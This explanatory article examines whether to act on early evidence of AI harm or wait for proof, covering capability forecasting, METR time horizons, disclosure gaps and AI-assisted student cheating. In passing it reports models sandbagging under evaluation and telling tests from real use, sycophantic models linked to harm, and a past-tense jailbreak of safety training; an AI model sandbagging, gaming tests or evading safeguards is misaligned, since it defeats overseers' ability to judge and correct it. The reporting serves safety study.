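# Acting on early evidence of AI harm or waiting for proof

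## The choice between acting early and waiting for evidence

The evidence dilemma is a choice that faces people responsible for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). They can act on a risk before there is good evidence of it, or they can wait for better evidence and perhaps be too late to act usefully. New technologies have often posed a version of this problem, but it is severe for AI because the abilities of AI systems can improve greatly within months, and researchers usually need longer to find out how the new abilities affect people. A capability jump is a large gain in ability that happens too fast for institutions to respond to. A mitigation is any measure that lowers the chance or size of a harm, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers or a halt in the training of a new model.

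The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for firm proof may leave people exposed to any risk that arrives quickly. The report's example is students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The report reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can do a wide variety of tasks. Governments agreed to support the review at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, and 96 experts contributed.

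The faster a risk emerges, Bengio added, the harder it is to manage by reacting and the more valuable preparation becomes. Suppose a university needs a year to redesign its examinations. If cheating with AI spreads over five years, the university can watch for a year or two, confirm that the problem is real, and still finish the redesign before most of the damage. If cheating spreads within one year, a redesign that begins at the first clear sign comes too late. Whether a response comes in time depends on how long it takes compared with the lead time, the interval between the first usable warning and the harm. Preparation shortens the response but does not make the risk more likely to be real. While the evidence is incomplete, nobody can be sure whether the risk will emerge or already has.

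Elsewhere, the same report uses slightly different wording and says that measures based on limited evidence might be "ineffective or unnecessary". These are separate mistakes. A measure was unnecessary if the harm was never coming, which better evidence about the risk would have shown. When a measure was ineffective, the harm may have been real, but decision-makers lacked evidence about the measure itself. Bengio also noted that companies and governments were building early-warning systems, some of which tie a mitigation to an observation named in advance, called a trigger.

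A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) restated the dilemma in the report's second edition, this time describing greater risks from acting early. Policymakers who move too soon may entrench interventions that do not work, or adopt some that do harm. An entrenched rule is worse than an unnecessary one that can be repealed, because it may stay in force after the evidence has turned against it. The second edition also has more about how slowly evidence emerges and less about sudden leaps. Bengio and colleagues traced the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers have and outsiders lack. They added that competition between companies and the slow pace of institutions cause problems even where evidence is available. If they are right, better evidence would ease the problem but not end it.

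The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), from a panel that Bengio co-chairs, gives a shorter version of the dilemma, in which policymakers need evidence to decide well, but the time for deciding may have passed before that evidence exists. This version omits the downside of acting too early, so readers who know only this version could easily conclude that sooner is always better. The panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

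### Four possible outcomes

In the simplest case, the decision-maker can either act or wait, and does not know whether the harm would occur if nobody acted.

| | Without action, the harm would occur | Without action, no harm would occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Act early** | The mitigation prevents or reduces the harm, if it works | False alarm: people bear the cost of the mitigation and gain nothing |
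| **Wait** | The harm occurs; it is a missed warning if usable evidence was available | Nobody pays for a needless measure |

A false alarm is a mitigation against a harm that would not have occurred. A missed warning is a harm that occurs after people had evidence of it and did not act. A harm that no test or report pointed to belongs in the same box of the table as a missed warning, but it would be unfair to blame anyone for waiting.

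Missed warnings and false alarms are not equally easy to see afterwards. A missed warning leaves victims and often leads to an inquiry. When a developer adds a safeguard and no attack follows, the result looks the same whether the safeguard stopped an attack or nobody was planning one, so it is easy to mistake a successful safeguard for a false alarm. There is also an opposite bias, because the losses from a genuine false alarm are often things that did not happen, such as a product that a small company never built, and nobody holds an inquiry into those. It is hard to say which bias is larger, and either one makes past decisions a poor guide to how cautious people should be.

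The table also leaves out time. Someone who waits this month can usually act next month with more evidence, but some steps remove that option. For example, a developer may publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. After that nobody can recall the copies, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. A developer who waits for evidence before the release can still withhold the weights, which is no longer possible afterwards.

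### Evidence of ability, of use and of harm

People who disagree about whether the evidence of a risk is thin sometimes have different kinds of evidence in mind. Evidence of ability shows that a model can do something dangerous, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software. Evidence of harmful use shows that people are using a model to do such things. Evidence of harm shows that someone has suffered as a result and, ideally, how many people have suffered and how badly.

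For deliberate misuse, evidence of what AI can do usually comes before evidence of harm, because developers test their models before release and most criminals can use them only afterwards. The evidence on hacking at the start of 2026 fits this order. In one competition, an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. AI companies' security analyses showed that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using AI. Yet Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. The gap remained in December, when *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) used hacking to illustrate that officials may know AI helps with certain tasks and still be unable to estimate how much it adds to the number or severity of attacks across an economy.

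The evidence on biological weapons was more limited. Models could supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices build such weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, it was hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials still held attackers back. Cases of harm from AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are is lacking.

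Requiring evidence of harm before acting means waiting until some people have been harmed. That may be tolerable for a new kind of fraud, where the early losses are small and people can learn from them. It is much harder to defend for a biological attack, where the first evidence of harm could be a catastrophe.

Harm can occur before any sign of it shows up in test results when it comes from a model's failings rather than its skills. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have had no warning. The United Nations panel cites several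 severe mental health incidents, including deaths, linked to AI systems that reinforce users' existing beliefs. User reports may be the first evidence of problems like these.

Evidence of ability has its own weakness. Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". The results often overstate what a model can do in practice, because many tests use multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer by shortcuts, and few reproduce the unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems of real work. But tests can also understate what a model can do. In experiments, models have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Testers also cannot think of everything. For example,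 researchers have got round models' safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

Tests for AI harm can err in either direction, so a high score can lead to a false alarm and a low score to a missed warning. Decision-makers therefore can't correct the results by marking them all down by a fixed amount. They have to ask how each test could have gone wrong.

### Who sees the evidence and who can act on it

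Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, get the most evidence of possible harm and get it first. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests. The leading ones also have stronger systems in house than any they offer the public. When a model runs on their own servers, they can watch how customers use it. They can respond to early evidence by slowing or stopping training, holding back a release or starting with a small group of users. After release, they can vet customers, close accounts and filter answers.

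An AI company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and much of the harm from a bad release falls on people who are not its customers. Bengio noted one incentive for caution, which is that a risky release can damage a company's reputation. It is unclear how strong that incentive is in practice.

Governments have less evidence than developers and get it later. The law requires some disclosures, but according to the United Nations panel, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. After a model's release, governments can use incident reports. Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each keep a database of incidents. Governments can also use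 developers' published usage figures, but these follow no common standard, and developers cannot monitor models that people download and run themselves. In a field such as biological weapons, where much of the relevant research is classified, some governments may well know things that the companies do not.

Governments, unlike companies, can bind every developer in a country at once, which reduces the fear of losing to a less careful rival. But they tend to use this power slowly. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, as Bengio and colleagues observed, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

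Universities, schools, hospitals and similar institutions mostly see the effects of AI, such as a change in students' essays. They rarely learn of a new ability before the public does, and they cannot alter another organisation's model. They can change their own procedures, sometimes within a term, and a university can decide how it examines its students without asking a developer or a legislature. Bengio and colleagues treat such steps as part of societal resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harms that other safeguards have failed to stop.

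Companies therefore tend to have the earliest evidence but may lose by acting on it, while governments have the broadest powers but get the evidence late. Disclosure rules can ease part of the dilemma by reducing the secrecy that keeps existing information from the people who need it. Another part comes from uncertainty that nobody can yet resolve, and only research and time can reduce it.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the precautionary principle

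In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, argued that a technology is easiest to control while it is young. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. Control gets harder because people and firms come to depend on the technology. This may be happening quickly with AI. Régis and colleagues quote OECD figures that put the share of firms using AI at 8.7% in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025.

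Collingridge thought forecasts of social effects were unreliable, so instead of better forecasting he recommended decisions whose mistakes are easy to detect and correct. Régis and colleagues describe a recent guide for policymakers that recommends a similar approach to AI, which involves reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harms can spread and preserving the capacity to adapt, rather than relying solely on predicting probabilities. This advice helps less where mistakes are hard to correct, such as after a model is published or a biological attack occurs.

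The precautionary principle is a rule for people in Collingridge's predicament. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. This wording is narrower than the principle's reputation, because it rules out one reason for delay but does not oblige governments to act against every conceivable danger.

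With AI, people disagree about how to apply those conditions. Judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires some estimate of the harm it would prevent, and Régis and colleagues point out that officials cannot confidently estimate the likelihood or severity of many emerging AI risks. The declaration also does not specify how much evidence turns a conjecture into a threat, so people who accept the principle can still disagree about the standard of proof.

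## Why AI capabilities and harms can arrive suddenly

AI harms can seem sudden for three reasons. A new model may be able to do something that earlier models could not. Models may have had an ability for some time before a cheap product brings it to millions of people. Or an ability may have grown steadily while scores on the usual tests barely changed and then rose sharply. An organisation that wants early warning therefore has to follow prices and products as well as new models, and understand how its tests work.

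### Small improvements over many steps

Many dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a company's network, take a long series of steps, and a single mistake can spoil the attempt. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent and cannot be repaired, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. Raising its reliability per step from 90% to 99% would therefore raise its success rate on a 20-step task from about 12% to about 82%.

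| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

When a model's score on individual steps gradually rises from 90% to 99%, its error rate falls tenfold, and it goes from usually failing at the whole task to usually completing it. Someone who graded individual steps might think little had changed. The model can also take on longer tasks. At 90% it has an even chance of getting through about 7 steps, and at 99% about 69.

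Real models don't fit this formula exactly. They can notice and fix some mistakes, so they may do better than it predicts. Their failures are also not independent. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the time human experts need for a task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Particular weaknesses therefore seem to matter as well as general reliability. Since developers overcome different weaknesses at different times, average success over many tasks should rise more gradually than in the table, though any one dangerous task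 could still become feasible quickly.

Repeated attempts can also make success much more likely. If attempts were independent, someone with a 12% chance of success on each one, who could try ten times and recognise a success, would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. GPT-5's results suggest that retrying helps on some tasks but not on others. It also helps some wrongdoers more than others. A hacker can often try again easily, but a novice working with scarce biological materials may not be able to.

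### When people start using an ability

A worker might need an hour to do a task herself and 15 minutes to check an AI system's attempt at it. If the attempt is bad, she has to do the whole task herself, so trying the AI first saves time on average only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. Under the simple formula above, a 20-step task reaches that success rate when reliability per step is about 93%. A rise from 92% to 94% would therefore give her a reason to start using AI. The calculation is similar for others in the same job, so many of them may switch within a few months of each other.

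A lower price or an easier interface can cause the same switch with no change in the model, as free chatbots probably did for student cheating. Users can also find ways to get more out of a model they already have. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) worry that an outsider could discover a technique that greatly strengthens models already on sale. Users everywhere would suddenly have abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

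Good data on AI use are scarcer than good data on AI capabilities. Todd's review of recent forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the share of work tasks done with AI help at 5.7% at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. This is faster growth than expected, but hardly a jump. However, an average over the whole economy could hide a very sudden change in one occupation.

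### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes tasks on which scores changed little at first as language models grew, then rose abruptly. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities emerge in this way, tests on today's models may give no warning of them.

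Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced most of the apparent jumps. Most of the cases they examined from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, used either multiple-choice accuracy or "exact match", which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. Exact match has the same arithmetic as a task with many steps. A model with a 50% chance of getting each of five symbols right gets the full answer about 3% of the time, while a model with a 90% chance per symbol gets it about 59% of the time.

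Schaeffer and colleagues then scored the models with metrics that give partial credit. They replaced exact match with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an answer into the correct one. For multiple-choice questions, they used the Brier score, which depends on how much probability a model gives to each option. Progress on these metrics was smoother and easier to predict.

Shah and colleagues accept that measurement explains much of the emergence seen so far, but note that people often care about the harsh measure. A program that is nearly right may not run, and an attack that nearly works may do no damage. Researchers may also find a measure that shows smooth progress only after they have seen a jump on the one they cared about. Schaeffer and colleagues gave good reason to think that the underlying progress was gradual, but that does not show that anyone could have predicted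 when models would start to succeed at the whole task.

Later work has made some progress towards such predictions. Ruan and colleagues (2024) argued that Wei and colleagues had too few models, since five data points spread over a huge range of sizes can make a smooth curve look like a step. Using results from many families of models, they accurately predicted abilities that had seemed emergent. Shah and colleagues note that testers can also run the same task thousands of times, which lets them detect a success rate of one in a thousand long before a model succeeds reliably. This doesn't help with tasks that the model never completes.

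The most recent work concerns METR's time horizon, which can also jump. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI, using a method that predicted results better than the standard one. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. If a model improves at a constant rate, its time horizon will therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 very quickly and take much longer to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A forecaster can use a curve like this to predict where the time horizon is likely to jump even if the model's rate of improvement hasn't changed.

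### Google DeepMind's case for gradual progress

Google DeepMind's safety plans rest on an assumption that Shah and colleagues call "approximate continuity". They expect general AI abilities to rise without large jumps as developers add computing power, data and research effort. If they are right, developers can project current trends forward, prepare safeguards for the next few generations of models and leave more remote dangers for later.

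Part of their argument applies to any technology that attracts a lot of effort. Thousands of researchers divide a big problem into many small ones. If progress requires solving all of these, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can replace one another, progress is the sum of many contributions and no single one matters much. Grace and colleagues searched the history of technology for extreme jumps and found several, each worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Since the search was extensive, they concluded that such jumps are rare.

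Results from language models give more direct support. When Owen (2024) extended trends across a tenfold increase in computing power, predictions of average scores on broad tests were off by at most 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within 1 point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but most reported jumps are smaller than 50 points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step. Their two examples are GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test designed to trip up language models. In both cases, training compute had grown about tenfold.

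These results are less reassuring for someone who plans by calendar time. The paper estimates that the computing power of the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, and finds that better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Together, those trends are equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power in roughly eleven months. A committee that reviews AI once a year could easily miss what changes between reviews. An error of 20 points is also large if it is the difference between a model that almost never completes an attack and one that sometimes does.

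Nor does the continuity assumption limit how fast the inputs can grow. Shah and colleagues set out a simple economic model of AI systems doing AI research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

Here θ is a constant, λ describes how much extra effort helps, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort would rise in proportion to A, which makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up without limit if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated the ratio of λ to β at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the typical estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model ignores the need for experiments, which makes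 it overestimate growth, but it also assumes that nobody builds more chips, which has the opposite effect.

Under this argument, AI could improve very quickly within a few months and still be "continuous", because research effort would have grown very quickly too. That view is reasonable for a developer, which knows how much effort it is putting in. It is less useful to a school or a regulator, which can't see that effort and whose procedures take just as long however fast AI research moves.

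Shah and colleagues can tolerate surprises in AI progress that are not too large, frequent or general. When progress is less predictable, they want a wider safety margin between the test result that prompts action and the ability thought dangerous. Wide margins cost money and cause more false alarms, and they concede that adequate protection would be unaffordable if progress were completely unpredictable.

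### The measured pace in 2025 and 2026

METR's time horizons are the longest record for checking this. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The 196-day rate amounts to about 3.6-fold growth a year, and the 89-day rate to about 17-fold. Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. With METR's older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or about 10-fold growth a year. METR also estimated, rather than measured, how long humans take on 26 of its 31 longest tasks.

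The trend looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although one kind of error could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a separate set of machine-learning problems and found a doubling time of 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026.

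By May 2026, though, the best models were near the top of METR's scale, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When a test runs out of hard questions, a real jump in ability can pass unnoticed. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described abilities as increasingly hard to measure. By then METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that progress remained exponential on some abilities, but that models were weaker where the work called for judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

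There is also evidence that developers have sped up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He used this to argue for slower development. METR staff who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

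That estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index that combines many tests, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

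If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods, so methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour, and if these matter about equally, effective labour has to rise by the square of that number, or roughly four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold. Each step is rough, but Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold.

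A surge of research labour followed by faster progress fits Shah and colleagues' argument. Other explanations fit it less well. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the acceleration to progress having become easier, so that the same effort achieved more. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user suggested that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a more modest acceleration, would match METR's data quite well. This is informal work based on a few data points, and a larger model is itself an increase in inputs. On balance, the continuity assumption has held up through 2025 and 2026, but the test is weak while developers keep their inputs secret.

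Companies' records of everyday use give the strongest reason to doubt that all this will reach the outside world quickly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures. At 80% reliability, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, Naam's reconstruction gives 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate for real tasks is about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly since June than the charts would predict. Critics have questioned the index that Naam used and have suggested that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible.

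Naam is probably right that people should not read METR's chart as a forecast of how soon AI will do a whole job. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that models do worse on messy ones. But this may not be a reason to worry less about hacking, because an attacker can often tell at once whether an exploit has worked. In that respect, hacking resembles METR's tasks more closely than most office work does.

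### How the forecasts did

Todd, a writer on AI, checked 18 months of predictions in October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress, which forecasters should be able to predict if it is smooth. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks that anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

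| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
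| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who expected faster AI progress than most, had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

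Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but most people see a gain of 2 points and expect about 2 more.

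Some forecasts held up. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out too high. One-year forecasts were also much more accurate than longer ones. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on most of the other tests. The exception was Cybench, where it was 20 points too low. This is a single result, but Cybench tests hacking, which made it the one most directly about a dangerous ability.

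Forecasters who updated often were still surprised during 2026. Cotra expected the best time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February, though this figure is very rough because so few tasks are that long. In November, METR's findings at Anthropic surprised even the AI Futures Project, a group known for its aggressive forecasts. Its most bullish member had given a 50% chance that AI would make human AI researchers unnecessary before 2029. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of the group's forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

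### Smooth progress and short warnings

Even when AI capabilities improve smoothly, institutions can have too little time to respond. The formula for many-step tasks gives a rough estimate of how much time they have. Suppose that people notice a dangerous ability when models succeed at the task 5% of the time, and that serious harm begins at 50%. Under the formula, the time horizon has to grow about 4.3-fold between those two points, whatever the length of the task. That is slightly more than two doublings, which take nearly fourteen months at METR's long-run rate and about six months at the rate since 2024.

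The university that needs a year to redesign its examinations would finish in time in the first case and half a year late in the second, although both trends are straight lines on a logarithmic chart. The real interval could be longer, because models overcome their weaknesses unevenly, or shorter, if a new product spreads the ability or the harm begins well before models succeed half the time.

Measurement also takes up some of the lead time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon, and outside reviews of a developer's safety claims can take months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered models as they stood on 15 July but came out sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed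 Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had its own evidence long before the review came out, but anyone relying on the review would have lost more than half of a six-month warning.

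## How AI-assisted cheating spread through schools and universities

Bengio gave no source in the executive summary for his claim that AI cheating became widespread within a year, and the later section that restates the evidence dilemma omits the example. Other evidence suggests he was right about how quickly students took up AI. But the evidence on cheating itself is at least as consistent with it becoming widespread over two years as over one, because nobody had a sound estimate until long after the first year.

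Estimates of how far AI-assisted cheating has spread depend on whether they count AI use, cheating or detected cheating. AI use includes asking a chatbot to explain a concept, which many universities allow. Cheating is use that breaks an assessment's rules, so the same act may be cheating in one course and required in another. Detected cheating is cheating that a school or university notices and can prove. For British students in 2023/24, the figures range from more than half for AI use to about one in 200 for proven cheating.

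### What educators knew in the first year

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Students already had other ways to cheat. *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of higher education institutions* (Katsamakas, Pavlov and Saklad, 2024) cites one study in which 15% of students had used an essay mill, a service that writes essays for money. ChatGPT could write an essay in seconds, for free and without involving another person.

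Educators recognized the risk of cheating early. For *Scientists' Perspectives on the Potential for Generative AI in their Fields*, Morris (2023) interviewed 20 scientists with links to Google's parent company in late January and February 2023. More than half worked mainly at universities or research institutes. Many of the 20 brought up AI-assisted cheating, although her script had no question about it.

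There was much less evidence that students were actually cheating. Two months after the release, according to Katsamakas and colleagues, estimates of the share of students who had used ChatGPT ranged from a fifth to over a third, and most of these users thought they had cheated. *Generative AI Perceptions* (2023), a survey at Texas A&M University, found that 73% of students had used ChatGPT by the spring, but only 5% said they had used it to solve homework, while more than 11% said their peers had. The gap suggests that some students were unwilling to admit it, though the 11% figure is not an estimate of how many did it, since several students may have had the same classmate in mind.

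Some institutions acted before any of these figures were available. In early January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, New York City's education department blocked it on school networks and devices. Students could still use it on their phones and at home, so the block could do little about cheating on homework, which was the main problem. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the block and wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for students and teachers. The harm was real and the ban's main fault was that it was ineffective, although people sometimes cite it as an overreaction to a harm that never came.

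The first before-and-after comparison in American high schools showed little sign of a crisis. Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues at Stanford University asked students the same questions about cheating before ChatGPT's release and again in 2023. The share who reported cheating in some way during the previous month was 60 to 70% before the release and about the same or slightly lower afterwards.

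This result is compatible with a rapid rise in AI-assisted cheating. If a student who used to copy a friend's homework starts copying from ChatGPT, cheating with AI goes up but the total does not change. The total also counts a student who cheats once a month the same as one who cheats every day. Still, a head teacher who read these surveys at the end of 2023 could reasonably have concluded there was no emergency.

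### How quickly students took up AI

The best record of students' AI use comes from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank that has surveyed undergraduates three times. The first survey was in late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. The second, *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025), covered 1,041 students. The latest, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), is based on a December 2025 poll of 1,054 students, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

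| Share of UK undergraduates | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used AI for assessed work | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| Have edited AI-generated text and put it in assessed work | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Have put AI-generated text directly in assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| Think it acceptable to put AI-generated text directly in assessed work | 3% | 6% | 15% |

Use of AI for assessed work must have been close to zero before November 2022, so a rise to 53% in about a year fits Bengio's description. Copying AI text straight into an assignment is closest to what most people mean by cheating. It had reached only 3% by then and grew more over the next two years.

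These figures need some care because HEPI asked students what they had "ever done", which counts someone who tried something once the same as someone who does it weekly. HEPI also changed its polling company after the first edition. By the latest edition, more students thought it acceptable to include AI text directly than had done it. Some of them may have been on courses that allow it, and others may have had a relaxed view of the rules.

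### Estimates of how many students cheat

Students who have cheated have good reason to hide it. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*, Delphino (2025) anonymously surveyed a computing class of 120, and more than 25% of respondents admitted to AI plagiarism. Only one student agreed to an interview.

Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment, which estimates how common a behaviour is without revealing who engaged in it. *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) reports one from August 2024. One group of students saw six harmless statements, such as one about wearing reading glasses, and said how many were true of them, but not which. A second group saw the same six plus a statement that they had used AI to cheat on a university assessment in the past 12 months. The difference between the two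 groups' averages gives the estimated share of students who had cheated. For example, averages of 2.50 and 2.72 would imply 22%, which was Newton's estimate.

Estimates of cheating can depend heavily on how students are asked. Newton cites a study in Vietnam in which 9.6% of students admitted to cheating with ChatGPT when asked directly, while a list experiment put the figure at 23.7%. List experiments encourage honesty but give less precise estimates, because answers to the harmless statements also vary by chance. Newton recruited roughly 300 students for each list in his main round. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about 1.2, which seems plausible for six statements, the margin of error is between 15 and 20 percentage points. The 22% therefore supports the conclusion that cheating was common more strongly than it supports any exact rate.

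A much larger American survey gave a lower figure. In spring 2024, Igor Chirikov, an education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and two colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public research universities, using indirect questions. According to Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the university, about two-thirds of the students used AI, and at least 9% of those users, or about 6% of all students, had cheated with it.

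Part of the gap between 6% and 22% probably comes from different definitions of cheating. The American survey counted students who submitted AI-generated content as their own while knowing that this might not be allowed. Newton let students decide what counted as cheating. Times Higher Education's *Universities need to ‘redefine cheating’ in age of AI* quotes two of his respondents who considered themselves cheats. One had told ChatGPT to write the work, and the other had asked it questions when stuck. Many lecturers would discipline only the first. Chirikov also called his numbers conservative, because they included only students who recognised that what they were doing was not allowed.

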